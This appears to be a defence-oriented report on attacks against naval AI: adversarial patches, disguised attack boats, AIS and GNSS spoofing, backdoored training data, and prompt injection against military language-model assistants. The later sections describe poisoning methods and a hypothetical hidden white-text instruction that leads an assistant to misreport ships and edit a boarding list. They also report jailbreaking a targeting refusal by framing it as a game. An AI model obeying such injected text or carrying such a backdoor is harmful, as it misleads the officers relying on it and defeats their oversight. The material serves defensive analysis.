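Here *x* is the original image, *y* its correct label, *f* the model with weights θ, and *L* the loss. The attacker looks for the change δ that makes the model most wrong, among all changes no larger than ε, a limit small enough that the change doesn't matter to a person. The letter *p* indicates how size is measured. A common measure is the largest change to any single pixel. With ε = 0.01, the attacker can then alter every pixel, but none by more than 1% of the brightness range.

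A toy example shows why such small changes can fool a model. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, and a model adds them up with weights of +0.01 or −0.01 to get a score for "warship". The attacker darkens each pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens each pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by only 0.0001, but together they lower it by 1, which could easily make the model label a warship as a trawler. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by about 0.01. Real networks are more complicated, but many behave roughly like this sum when the changes are small.

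An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate how to change each pixel to mislead it. Without a copy, an attacker can try many changes and keep those that work, or develop the change on a substitute model and hope it also works on the target. In *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness*, Walter, Barrett and Tam (2025) used calculation and trial and error against software for uncrewed vessels, and made it report contacts that did not exist.

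### From a file to a hull

An enemy who wants to change pixels directly has to get between the camera and the classifier, and anyone that far inside a ship's network could attack it in other ways. An adversarial patch doesn't require this access. The attacker changes the pixels inside a small area of an image as much as necessary, then prints that area and fixes it to a vessel.

An attacker who uses a printed patch at sea loses most of the control that a digital attack offers. Printers cannot reproduce every colour, and fine detail disappears with distance. The camera records the patch at unpredictable angles and sizes, through glare, spray and motion blur. An attacker can allow for this by choosing a pattern that works on average over many simulated views, but this usually makes the pattern less effective in any one of them.

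Walter, Barrett and Tam (2023), in *A Red Teaming Framework for Securing AI in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, tested printed patterns at sea with the Bauza, an experimental uncrewed Royal Navy vessel operated by the University of Plymouth. They had already poisoned the model's training data so that it would mislabel any vessel showing a multicoloured pattern, which made the attack easier than one using an ordinary patch. The pattern worked, but the position of the sun had a large effect, and salt and water droplets on the camera housing weakened both the attack and the model's normal performance.

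The team tried sizes from A4 to two metres by one, and the larger ones worked at longer range. Bright patterns also did better than marine camouflage. This is a drawback for the attacker, because a lookout with binoculars would notice a bright two-metre panel on a hull.

Ships photographed from above are another possible target. *Adversarial Patch Attack for Ship Detection via Localized Augmentation* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks on three detectors, using a public collection of 1,061 overhead images. The detectors found 99% of the ships without patches and between 36% and 44% with them, and the reported attack success rate was 49–58%. Patches of random noise succeeded only 7–11% of the time, so most of the effect came from the pattern rather than from covering part of the ship. A patch developed on one detector succeeded 31–50% of the time against another of the same family.

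Liu and colleagues hid half the ships in an image, a success rate they call relatively low compared with attacks on everyday photographs. They explain that ships are large and the patch is small, so it cannot cover the features a detector uses to recognise a ship. Their best results also required access to the target model, and they did not print any of the patches. An enemy would have to lay a patch across a real deck, where the weather or the satellite's viewing angle could stop it from working.

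### A disguised boat in harbour traffic

The most relevant test for a naval officer is in *When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026), which studies uncrewed surface vessels. A remote operator or software steers these boats, which sometimes carry explosives. Houthi forces in Yemen have used converted patrol boats, purpose-built hulls and fishing boats, some carrying dummies, which can make a boat look crewed. One converted patrol boat could reach 45 knots with a 454 kg warhead. At 40 knots, a boat covers five nautical miles in under eight minutes.

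The study assumes a port or an anchored ship protected by radar and by shore cameras with a learned detector. Warships are vulnerable in such places. In October 2000, two suicide bombers in a small boat killed 17 sailors on the destroyer USS *Cole* while it was refuelling in Aden.

Reifschneider trained three detectors, which found undisguised attack boats in 91–96% of test images, and then digitally added patches to the hulls. An attacker who had the exact model hid the boat in 18% of attempts on one detector and 23% on another. Attackers who had only a related model succeeded about as often, in 18–29% of attempts, and those who faced an unfamiliar design succeeded in 5–8%. Each rate comes from only 33 to 37 images, so small differences mean little. The gap between 29% and 5% is more likely to be real, which suggests that keeping a fielded model's design secret has some value.

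A patch that hides the boat from the camera does not hide it from the radar. A simple presence check raises an alarm whenever the radar has a track where the camera reports nothing, so the patch draws attention to the boat. An attacker would do better to make the camera report a harmless boat. Reifschneider tried 420 patch configurations for this purpose, and none worked.

Those 420 trials reused a few dozen images and one method of making patches, so they are weaker evidence than 420 independent trials would be. Independent trials with the same result would mean that the true success rate was probably below 0.7%. Reifschneider also cites earlier work in which a patch made a detector label a car as a bus in more than 90% of trials, including physical ones. Smaller targets and scarcer training data might explain the difference, but the study did not test either explanation.

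An attacker can use physical disguise without knowing anything about the model. If a hull is finished to look like a speedboat, the model can label it "recreational". The camera and the radar both detect a boat, so the presence check raises no alarm.

The proposed defence checks whether a boat is moving as vessels with its label normally do. It uses two limits for each type of vessel, one for speed and one for closing rate, which is how fast the distance to the protected ship or berth is shrinking. For recreational craft, the limits are 21.9 knots for speed and 10.9 knots for closing rate. The closing-rate limit is much lower because pleasure boats often go fast but seldom head straight for a warship. A speedboat heading directly for the ship at 20 knots has a closing rate of 20 knots, while one passing by at the same speed closes the distance slowly.

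No public recordings of such attacks exist, so Reifschneider simulated them using a week of AIS tracks recorded along the US coast in June 2023. Each boat follows a real, harmless approach up to a chosen distance and then makes a simulated run at the target. When boats labelled as recreational began a direct run within four nautical miles, at 15 to 20 knots, the closing-rate check flagged 94–95% of them. The speed check flagged 12%, mostly boats that had already triggered it during the harmless part of their track.

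The simple rule did better than three more complex statistical models. The best of those models caught about 80% of the same runs, and the other two caught 12% or less. An officer can also explain the rule to the relieving officer in one sentence, by saying that pleasure boats do not usually come straight at the ship that fast.

An attacker who knows the rule can approach at an angle, which lowers the closing rate. If the boat goes fast, the speed check catches it. If it stays under both limits, it needs at least 31 minutes to arrive from six nautical miles, which gives other sensors and patrol boats more time. The dangerous variation is a slow, angled approach followed by a late turn towards the target. The checks still flagged 92% of the boats that turned one nautical mile out, but the median warning was half a minute.

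Half a minute is of little use to a watch officer who must identify the boat, warn it and get permission to fire. A detection rate therefore means little without a warning time. Either check left about five minutes for direct runs at about 30 knots that began four nautical miles out, but no time for runs that began at one mile or less.

The study was done entirely on computers, without putting a patch or disguise on a real boat. The simulated attackers changed speed instantly and did not weave. The study used AIS tracks in place of radar tracks, although many small boats do not carry AIS, and radar tracks break up and pick up false echoes. It also assumes that the system always matches the boat on camera with the right radar track, which is difficult in a crowded harbour. Finally, it assumes that the protected ship stays still. A moving ship changes the closing rate of everything around it,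 so its crew could not simply adopt these limits. Reifschneider presents the results as a way to choose what to test next, and they are good evidence for that purpose.

### One alarm in 130

Together, the two checks raised a false alarm on 4.9% (37 of 757) of all the harmless encounters that Reifschneider had set aside for testing. The rate was 12.3% (31 of 253) for recreational craft, the most plausible disguise for a fast attack boat.

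Suppose one in every 1,000 recreational craft is hostile. Out of 100,000 craft, 100 are hostile and 99,900 are harmless. With a detection rate of 94% and a false-alarm rate of 12.3%, the system flags 94 hostile craft and about 12,290 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in 130 is real.

One attacker per 1,000 boats is also a very high rate for most harbours. If one boat in 100,000 were an attacker, only about one alarm in 13,000 would be real. In a harbour with 200 pleasure boats a day, the watch would get about 25 alarms a day and a real one roughly every year and a half.

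The false-alarm rate may also be an underestimate. The harmless boats whose tracks Reifschneider used to build the attacks had come unusually close to the target, and the closing-rate check alone flagged 31% of them. If that rate applied to a busy anchorage, and one boat in 1,000 were still hostile, about one alarm in 330 would be real.

An officer who fired on every alarm would attack about 130 harmless boats for each hostile one. After checking a hundred speedboats without finding an attacker, an officer may also stop checking. Still, an alarm makes a boat about 7.6 times as likely to be hostile as before, and a boat that passes both checks has only about one chance in 14,600 of being an attacker. The system is therefore useful for deciding where to point a camera first, but its alarms are a very poor reason to open fire.

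A simple second check greatly raises the share of suspect boats that are hostile. Suppose a patrol boat or a radio call clears 95% of the harmless boats and wrongly clears 10% of the attackers. About 85 attackers and 614 harmless boats would then remain, so one in eight would be hostile. That is still far too few to justify shooting, but enough to justify sending an armed boat. The second check has to rely on something other than the boat's appearance and motion, because the attacker has already disguised those. It also takes time, so the length of the warning matters as much as the alarm itself.

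### Making the sensors check each other

Sensor fusion offers a broader defence, because an enemy who can fool a camera may not be able to fool the radar at the same time. Walter and colleagues tested this idea in 2025 with data the Bauza collected off Plymouth. Their system runs separate detectors on the camera, radar and AIS pictures, and each detector gives every contact a confidence between 0 and 1. The system then checks whether other sensors detect the same contact, whether the positions match, and whether details such as the vessel's size agree. It raises the confidence by a fixed amount for each check the contact passes and lowers it by the same amount for each check it fails.

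The team added the size check after red-team tests fooled its basic fusion system with a false AIS message and a buoy. The message reported a ship at the buoy's position, so the radar and camera detected an object there. Comparing sizes exposes the deception because a buoy returns a smaller radar echo than a tanker.

Four experiments measured the average gap between the system's confidence and the truth. When a contact is false, the correct confidence is 0, so an error of 0.70 means the system was 70% confident in a contact that did not exist.

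| Experiment by Walter and colleagues | Error without fusion | Error with fusion | Error with another defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.38 | 0.25 | not tested |
| Small changes across the image | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.33 (image compression) |
| Patch aimed at the camera model | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.43 (training on patches) |
| One false AIS or radar contact | 0.71 | 0.00 | not tested |
| Three false contacts | 0.80 | 0.69 | not tested |
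| Five false contacts | 0.78 | 0.64 | not tested |

Fusion completely rejected the patches, because neither radar nor AIS confirmed the objects that the camera model reported. Fusion also improved confidence in real contacts when there was no attack. Training the camera model on example patches helped much less and slightly reduced its normal accuracy.

The results for false signals are more mixed than the paper's headline of "up to 100%". The system rejected a single false contact completely, but with three false contacts its average confidence in them was still 69%. Walter and colleagues suggest that more contacts give the defence more to work with, and the error does fall slightly between three contacts and five, but it rises sharply between one and three. The likely reason for this rise is that several false AIS and radar contacts can confirm each other, so an enemy with enough transmitters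 could exploit the system's logic.

Fusion also did worse than ordinary image compression against small changes across the whole image, probably because the experiment combined the three displays into one image before passing it to the three separate detectors. An attacker who altered that image could therefore create a radar contact and an AIS contact at the same time. However, compression can erase the small, distant vessels that a crew most needs to find early.

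The approach depends on the assumption that false radar contacts are hard to produce. That seems reasonable if the attacker is a criminal with a cheap transmitter, but it is less safe against a navy, since navies have used decoys and deceptive jamming against radar for decades. A warship's crew should therefore treat the perfect scores as evidence only about simple attacks.

### False ships and false positions

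Crews at sea rely on signals that are easy to fake. AIS has no built-in way to prove who sent a message, and crews enter a ship's name and type by hand. Satellite navigation is vulnerable because its signals are very faint when they arrive. Jamming covers them with noise, so the receiver loses its position and the crew usually notices. Spoofing is harder to notice because the receiver may go on showing a position that looks normal.

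On 22 November 2026, during the US blockade of Iran, ship-tracking websites showed an Iranian supertanker called the *Khat Shekan*, or "Line Breaker", starting to leave the Persian Gulf. By the next day its signals placed it beyond the American forces, which would have made it the first ship to break through since the blockade resumed in July. gCaptain's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026) reports that the ship probably does not exist. It had no International Maritime Organization number, the permanent identifier of a merchant ship, and no record of earlier voyages. Several other tracking services did not show it, and the tracking company MarineTraffic concluded that someone had spoofed its AIS signal.

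Analysts exposed the tanker by checking records that the signal's sender did not control. Software such as the Iris tool, which only compares a contact's behaviour with its claimed identity, might have missed the deception, because a false track can move at the speed of a loaded tanker. A radar within range would have quickly shown whether a ship was there. A headquarters that relied on AIS in waters far from any radar might send an aircraft to look for a ship that was not there.

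The blockading forces do not have to rely on AIS alone. JMIC's *Blockade Enforcement* (2026), a notice from the Joint Maritime Information Center, which advises merchant ships, explains that American forces may question, visit and search neutral vessels. It also lists the papers that a ship should have ready, such as its certificate of registry and bill of lading. These checks are slow, but they can expose a false AIS signal with no ship behind it, because there will be no master to answer the radio and no vessel to board.

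False signals can also make warships appear to be where they are not. In June 2021, AIS tracks showed the British destroyer HMS *Defender* and the Dutch frigate *Evertsen* approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, on the Black Sea, while webcams showed both ships moored in Odesa. Nothing happened as a result, but in a tense week a commander ashore who saw only the tracks could have read them as a provocation.

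A false position is more dangerous when the ship's own crew believes it. The container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground near Jeddah, in the Red Sea, on 10 May 2025. Its earlier AIS data showed large jumps and once placed it about 80 km inland, according to Maritime Risk International's *Spoofing grounding* (2025). A tracking company concluded that fake signals had given the crew inaccurate positions, according to Schuler's *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding* (2025). Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* explains that a team relying on electronic charts can misjudge its position without any visible error.

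The jumps are strong evidence of interference, but it is less certain that this caused the grounding. The ship's owner has not publicly confirmed that it did, and the shipping association BIMCO writes only that the ship "allegedly" ran aground after spoofing. A crew near a shoal normally also has radar, a depth sounder and a view from the bridge, and why these did not prevent the accident matters as much as the false signal.

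Other ships in the Red Sea had similar trouble that month. The *Informational Message to the Shipping Industry* (2025) from EUNAVFOR ASPIDES, the European Union's naval mission there, describes several matching reports of disruption that lasted for hours and forced ships to use backup methods. *GPS Spoofing Suspected in Containership’s Grounding Near Jeddah Port* (Schuler, 2025) cites the maritime data company Windward, which found that false position jumps averaged 6,300 km in early 2025, up from 600 km in the previous quarter. A navigator can easily recognise a jump of that size as false, but would have much more trouble spotting a drift of a few hundred metres, which can be enough to ground a ship near a shoal.

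Interference has since become routine around the Strait of Hormuz. Harding (2026) reports in *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* that it affects up to 1,000 ships a day. Only about 138 ships a day passed through the strait before the war, so the figure must include vessels at anchor and in the surrounding waters. Shipping companies are retraining crews in traditional navigation, a skill Babick wants the US Navy to recover. MSCIO (2025), an EU maritime security centre, had already advised ships in the Red Sea to consider non-electronic navigation methods.

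These attacks are a nuisance and sometimes a danger, but missiles and drones have done more harm. In August 2026, UKMTO, the British office that collects incident reports from merchant ships, counted 16 projectile strikes around Hormuz in a month (*Voluntary Reporting Area Overview*, 2026). It judged physical threats a greater concern than electronic disruption, reports of which had fallen since a peak in March. The balance may have shifted a little since then. In September, JMIC (2026) described interference in the Gulf as recurring and in line with earlier reports, but by 12 November it had reported an increase (JMIC, 2026).

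### When fusion helps

Combining sensors helps most when the same trick cannot fool them all. Suppose an attack fools each of two sensors 20% of the time. If the failures are independent, both sensors fail together only 4% of the time. If the same trick works on both, that figure stays at 20%, and the second sensor adds confidence but no protection. Radar and a camera work well together because paint that fools the camera does not alter a radar track. AIS and an electronic chart are a poor combination, since both normally depend on satellite navigation.

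The ship's own position is the input most likely to corrupt the rest of the data. Radar measures a contact's distance and direction from the ship, and the system adds that measurement to the ship's position to place the contact on a shared map. If spoofing moves the ship three miles east on the map, every radar contact also moves three miles east. The crew can still defend itself, because the distances and directions from the ship remain correct. But when the ship sends its tracks to others, a second ship with a correct position may report the same boat three miles from where the first ship placed it. Headquarters could then see two boats on its map or attach the wrong identity to one of them. Warships reduce this risk with encrypted satellite signals and with inertial navigation, which works out the position from the ship's own movements.

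A single false label can do similar damage. If an enemy broadcasts a tanker's identity over AIS close to a real radar contact, a fusion system may merge the two into one track. The officer then sees a tanker at a position confirmed by radar, although the radar has confirmed only that something is there. The merged track looks more reliable than the AIS message alone, but that message is still the only evidence that the contact is a tanker.

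Designers also have to decide what the system should do when its sensors disagree. Walter and colleagues lower the confidence score of a contact that other sensors fail to confirm, and show the operator the lower score. This helps a vessel avoid swerving around false contacts, but it could endanger a warship in harbour. An attack boat that sends no AIS signal also lacks confirmation, and lowering its score could move it down the list of threats. Reifschneider treats a radar track without a camera detection as a reason for an alarm, which is safer against attack but makes more work for the watch.

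The war has made it harder to interpret a missing AIS signal. According to JMIC, Iranian attacks and harassment in the strait fall particularly on ships that keep AIS on, so an honest captain has good reason to switch it off. UKMTO notes that its traffic maps leave out ships that cross with AIS off. Its lists for a single day also include ships falsely flying the flags of Senegal, Mali, Madagascar and Nicaragua. A missing or false identity might pick out a handful of suspicious vessels in peacetime, but near Hormuz it may belong to a frightened merchant crew, a smuggler or an attacker. A fusion system calibrated on peacetime traffic would treat all of them alike.

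A watch officer can handle much of this deception if the display shows which sensors support each part of a track. A label such as "radar contact, speedboat on camera, no AIS" shows the officer what to check next, which a single symbol marked "recreational, 87%" does not. The officer can then look for evidence outside the control of whoever sent the suspect signal, such as a radar echo of the right size, a registry entry or a voice on the radio.

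## Corrupting the system itself: poisoned data, hidden instructions and suppliers

An enemy who corrupts the model that processes a ship's camera images could cause errors on every ship that carries it, whereas disguising a boat works only on the cameras that see it. The enemy could corrupt the model months in advance, in a contractor's office or on a public website.

### Backdoors in the training data

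Take a hypothetical navy that hires a contractor to label 200,000 photographs of ships. An employee in an enemy's pay slips in 300 photographs of missile boats with a yellow tarpaulin over the wheelhouse, all labelled "fishing vessel". The training software then searches for the weights that make the total error as small as possible:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\sum_{(x,y)\in D} L\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big)\;+\;\sum_{x\in P} L\big(f_\theta(x+t),\,y'\big)$$

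*D* is the set of clean photographs *x* with their labels *y*, and *P* is the set of missile boats. The trigger *t* is the tarpaulin, and *y′* is the false label. As before, *f* is the model with weights θ, and *L* is the loss. Unlike an attacker with an adversarial patch, this attacker gets the training software to change the weights. The total loss is lowest when the model labels ordinary ships correctly and labels anything under a yellow tarpaulin a fishing vessel. The second rule adds almost nothing to the loss on clean photographs, because they hardly ever show the tarpaulin. Researchers call this kind of hidden behaviour a backdoor.

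The navy then tests the model on 10,000 new photographs. If none of them shows a yellow tarpaulin, the model scores about as well as a clean one would. If two of them do and the model gets both wrong, its accuracy drops by 0.02 percentage points, which nobody would notice. A tester who knew the trigger could find the backdoor in a minute, but the trigger could be any colour, shape or object. Walter, Barrett and Tam planted a backdoor of roughly this kind for their sea trials with the Bauza.

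Poisoning a language model may not require a corrupt employee, because developers train these models on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of that text, such as 0.1%, which for a large model means an impractical amount of writing. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the training text, in which a short trigger phrase was followed by gibberish.

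With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it. The attack failed with 100 documents. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens (word fragments), or 0.00016% of the largest training set. The team saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, where a finished model is trained further on a smaller set of examples. There the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

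Gibberish is a nuisance that a staff would notice at once. Anthropic cautions in its summary of the study that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that the result makes poisoning more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could make a leading model leak secrets.

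A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, answered part of this. They built agents, here meaning models that can run commands on a computer, and poisoned only the first stage of training. The trigger was an ordinary-looking file path containing a company's name, which was meant to make the agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice. The largest agent, with 4 billion parameters, did so at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of the test requests. A success rate of about 8% per try would be enough to produce that figure. After the first stage, the poisoned models of that size averaged 58.5% on standard ability tests and the clean one 58.3%, so a buyer could not have detected the poisoning from these scores.

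The 92.7% result required roughly 500,000 poisoned documents, though. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, the figure was 10.5%, and it fell to 1.4% in a single training run with 2,500 documents. Those 2,500 documents held about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 longer documents that reliably produced gibberish. The dangerous behaviour was far weaker than the harmless one for a similar volume of planted text. The two experiments differ in other ways too, but the comparison suggests that 250 is a poor estimate of how many documents an enemy would need to plant a useful backdoor in a military assistant.

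Someone who can reach the fine-tuning data needs much less. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), 90 poisoned examples out of 24,500 created a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time. Further clean training, in which the model learned which of two answers people prefer, then switched the backdoor off. But the same kind of training barely weakened the backdoor that Hu and colleagues had planted earlier in the process, so a navy can't count on later training to clean a model. It can at least guard its own fine-tuning data, which is small enough for people to check and which outsiders can't alter by publishing a web page.

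A backdoor with an ordinary-looking trigger is especially hard to catch in military testing. The trigger could be the name of a real strait, for example. If testers ashore used an exercise with invented place names, the backdoor would never activate, but in a war nearly every report would contain the trigger.

In a Naval Postgraduate School study of a related problem, *Enhancing Trust in Battle-Management Systems That Use Artificial Intelligence*, Rowe (2023) trained eight standard kinds of model to recognise types of ship from AIS tracks, then altered the tracks by varying amounts. Some models lost a great deal of accuracy, while one dropped only from 100% to 99.7%. A perfect starting score is somewhat suspect, because a model can get one by memorising the ships it is later tested on. Rowe found no major vulnerability, because changes big enough to ruin the results were easy to spot in the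 data. The study gives little reassurance about backdoors, because Rowe altered only the data the models received in use, not their training data.

Rowe's proposed defence is still useful. It runs several different kinds of model on the same input and treats frequent disagreement as a sign of manipulation. Against a backdoor, this would work only if the models were trained on different data. Two models trained on the same 300 doctored photographs would probably both classify the missile boat as a fishing boat.

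### Instructions hidden in what a model reads

A language model receives the developer's standing instructions, the officer's question and any accompanying documents as one sequence of tokens. Training teaches the model to give some parts more authority than others, but nothing in the model enforces the difference, so it can treat a sentence in a document as an order. A Wharton study of generative AI in the US military, published by the Mack Institute, describes this as the model confusing data with instruction.

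A fleet headquarters might use an AI assistant to summarise the night's intercepted messages, port notices and shipping companies' web pages. An enemy could add a line of white text on a white background to one company's page, instructing any AI that processes the page to describe the company's ships as already inspected. The officer would get a fluent summary containing that false claim and never see the hidden line. If the assistant can only write, the damage is one false sentence, which a careful officer might check. If it can also act through tools, for example by editing the list of ships to board, it could follow the instruction and remove a ship from that list before anyone reads the summary.

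Even an authorised user's wording can change what a model will do. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) found that commercial models that refused to mark military targets in images usually complied once testers presented the task as a game.

The security company Gray Swan tested hidden instructions in a public competition. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3%. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Among the types of scenario, the rate was highest, at 4.8%, where the model worked through tools such as email and databases. In most scenarios, an attempt counted only if the model took the harmful action and its answer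 gave the user no hint of it. In one scenario, a marketing email contained a hidden instruction to mark an urgent message as read and leave it out of the summary. A similar instruction could make a naval assistant leave out an urgent contact report.

The contestants saw the whole preceding conversation and knew which action they had to trigger. A foreign intelligence service would rarely know that much about a headquarters, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for a single exchange. But a foreign service can try many times. VentureBeat, a technology site, reports February 2026 figures showing that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. With 200 attempts, the rate rose to 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. In a restricted programming task, all 200 attempts failed. An attack success rate is therefore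 of little use to a commander without the setting and the number of attempts.

Newer models resist attacks much better. In September 2026, Anthropic published results for Claude Fable 5.1 on a fixed collection of attacks from Gray Swan's competitions. A single attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time, and an attacker allowed fifteen attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. For most other companies' leading models, the figure after fifteen attempts was between 24% and 53%.

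Even a 0.1% success rate is high for a headquarters that processes a lot of foreign text. If an enemy plants 500 hostile passages, each with an independent 0.1% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 39%.

Good scores on a fixed collection of attacks also go out of date. In July, *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reported an attack success rate of 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 after fifteen attempts. By September the rate had risen to 4.8%, after Gray Swan added new scenarios and attacks. Anthropic warns that a fixed list of known attacks can give a false sense of security, and also reports tests with attack software that learns from its failures. Given 200 attempts at each of 40 programming tasks, that software succeeded at least once against Fable 5.1 in 31 tasks and against Claude Sonnet 5 in only 7, although Sonnet 5 had done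 worse than Opus 5 on the fixed collection in July. A navy choosing between these models could reasonably pick either, depending on which test it read.

A model that has to run on a ship's own hardware will often be small. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) reports that instructions hidden in technical documents worked 84–90% of the time on three small models whose weights anyone can download, and 10.7% of the time on Claude Sonnet 5. Those small models are now old and better ones exist, but the size of the gap suggests that the independence from the cloud that Babick wants could mean using a model that is easier to manipulate. Injected text can also do harm when the attacker's instruction fails. In the *INFUSE* (2026) tests, GPT-4o-mini completed 77.5% of its assigned tasks without an attack and 62.6% when the material contained one.

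### What defences achieve

One defence screens incoming text for anything that looks like an instruction. In Anthropic's test with the learning attacker, screening cut the number of programming tasks in which attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded from 31 to 18, which was still almost half of the tasks.

Developers also train models to ignore attacks, but this can backfire. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, describes research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. A large collection may contain the same attack thousands of times, so its size is a poor guide to how much a model can learn from it.

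A third approach is to limit what successful injections can do. Defense News reports that the US Army has awarded contracts worth at least $11 million for Ask Sage, a tool that lets users restrict which Army data a language model can reach. Liav Caspi, a former member of an Israeli cyberwarfare unit, compared a hijacked model behind such restrictions to an insider locked in one room. The model could still mislead anyone who queries it.

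Designers can go further and separate the model that reads from the model that acts. In a hypothetical version for a fleet headquarters, the first model reads foreign text but can only fill in a form with a ship's name, position and time. The second model has the tools but receives only the form. A hidden instruction could still put a false position in the form, but it couldn't send a message or delete a track. This separation makes the assistant less useful, because much of what an analyst wants from an intercepted message doesn't fit in a form.

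Schneier, a security specialist, argues that prompt injection is impossible to prevent in general, although developers are getting much better at blocking specific attacks. OpenAI's chief information security officer has called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem". Schneier's claim is plausible for models that process instructions and data as one stream. Future models may keep them apart, but a navy fielding software in 2026 has to plan for the models it can buy.

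GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general-purpose platform, started with Google's Gemini for Government. TechRadar's *Pentagon launches new Gemini based AI platform* cites experts who warned that prompt injection could enable espionage. A spring 2026 comparison by VentureBeat found that Google had published no prompt injection results for its Gemini 3 models, while Anthropic and OpenAI had published some for theirs. Outside tests provide some results. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had already beaten at least one model, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. In the September test, Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most resistant model from any company other than Anthropic, with attacks succeeding 9.2% of the time after fifteen attempts.

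All this is indirect evidence about GenAI.mil, since testers generally use the public versions of these models and the government's version may have different filters. The danger also depends on what the platform connects to. An attacker can steal or break little through a chatbot that only answers questions about a pasted paragraph, but a great deal through one with access to a staff's mailboxes and shared folders. CIS's *Prompt Injections* (2026), a warning to American state and local governments, reports that hostile groups are already testing such attacks to steal sensitive information and get into networks.

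### What suppliers deliver

A navy that downloads a model receives a file of several billion numbers, and reading them will not show whether the model contains a backdoor. A digital signature shows only that nobody has changed the file since the publisher signed it. If someone poisoned the model during training, the publisher signed it without knowing.

The model also needs other software to run, and attackers can exploit flaws in that software. *Last Week in AI Security* (2026), a news digest, lists a flaw in vLLM, a program that runs language models on servers, that could let an attacker take over the machine with a malicious video link. It also lists a flaw in PyTorch, a widely used library for building models, that defeated a setting meant to make weight files safe to open. If a destroyer's assistant had the vLLM flaw and processed links from intercepted messages, an enemy could take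 control of the computer without fooling the model. Installing the corrected version of the software fixes flaws like these, but a ship that has stopped transmitting may have to wait for it.

Hosting a model ashore in a commercial cloud brings other risks. FedTech (2025) advises the Defense Department to guard against attackers who plant malicious code in a rented server's firmware, the built-in software that starts the machine. It also warns of intruders who take control of cloud resources, possibly including a hosted language model. A navy can avoid some of these risks by running its own computers, if it can afford enough of them.

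Remote updates can change a model's behaviour without changing its name. A crew might keep watching for the wooden boats its classifier used to miss, although the updated version misses grey inflatables instead. An enemy who got into the supplier's update system could cause the same confusion deliberately and choose which boats the classifier misses.

Customers of a commercial AI service can find it hard to know which model is answering. In 2026, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused some test requests and passed others to the less capable Opus 4.8, and even professional testers could not readily tell which model they were getting. Anthropic had also planned to alter requests without telling the user in a narrow set of cases concerning AI development, but it dropped the plan within 48 hours after heavy criticism, as thezvi recounts in *Claude Fable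 5 and Mythos 5*. These were safety measures on a public service, and a frozen copy on a government's own computers would not change in this way. But a navy that buys access to a remote service should ask whether the model it tested is the one it will get in a crisis.

Depending on one supplier makes all of these problems worse. If a whole fleet uses the same model, an attack that works on one ship will probably work on all of them, and the navy may struggle to replace the model quickly, as the Pentagon did with Claude. Buying from a second company gives limited protection, because attacks that beat one model can also beat others. Dziemian and colleagues found that 44 attacks which had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in their competition, worked between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. But none of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models,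 worked on Opus 4.5. So a second model is useful if it is at least as hard to fool as the first.

### What conventional cybersecurity leaves open

In an ordinary intrusion, an enemy might steal an officer's password, log in to the track database and delete a contact. Defenders have several chances to notice. The login may come from an unusual location, and the intruder may have to run unapproved software or move between parts of the network. The deletion is also logged under the officer's name, which is suspicious if the officer was asleep at the time.

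With prompt injection, the officer logs in normally and opens a document that staff are allowed to open. The approved assistant then deletes the contact, using the officer's own permissions. FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms, advises them that prompt injection misuses authorised access, whereas traditional cybersecurity concentrates on preventing unauthorised access.

| Measure | What it is good at stopping | What can still go wrong |
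|---|---|---|
| Access control | Outsiders reading or changing files | An approved assistant misuses an officer's permissions |
| Signed software | Tampering after the publisher signs the model | The model had a backdoor before signing |
| Segmentation (dividing a network into separate parts) | An intruder moving from an office network to a combat system | Staff carry hostile text across in a legitimate report |
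| Logs | An intruder acting without leaving a trace | The log shows what the model did but not why |

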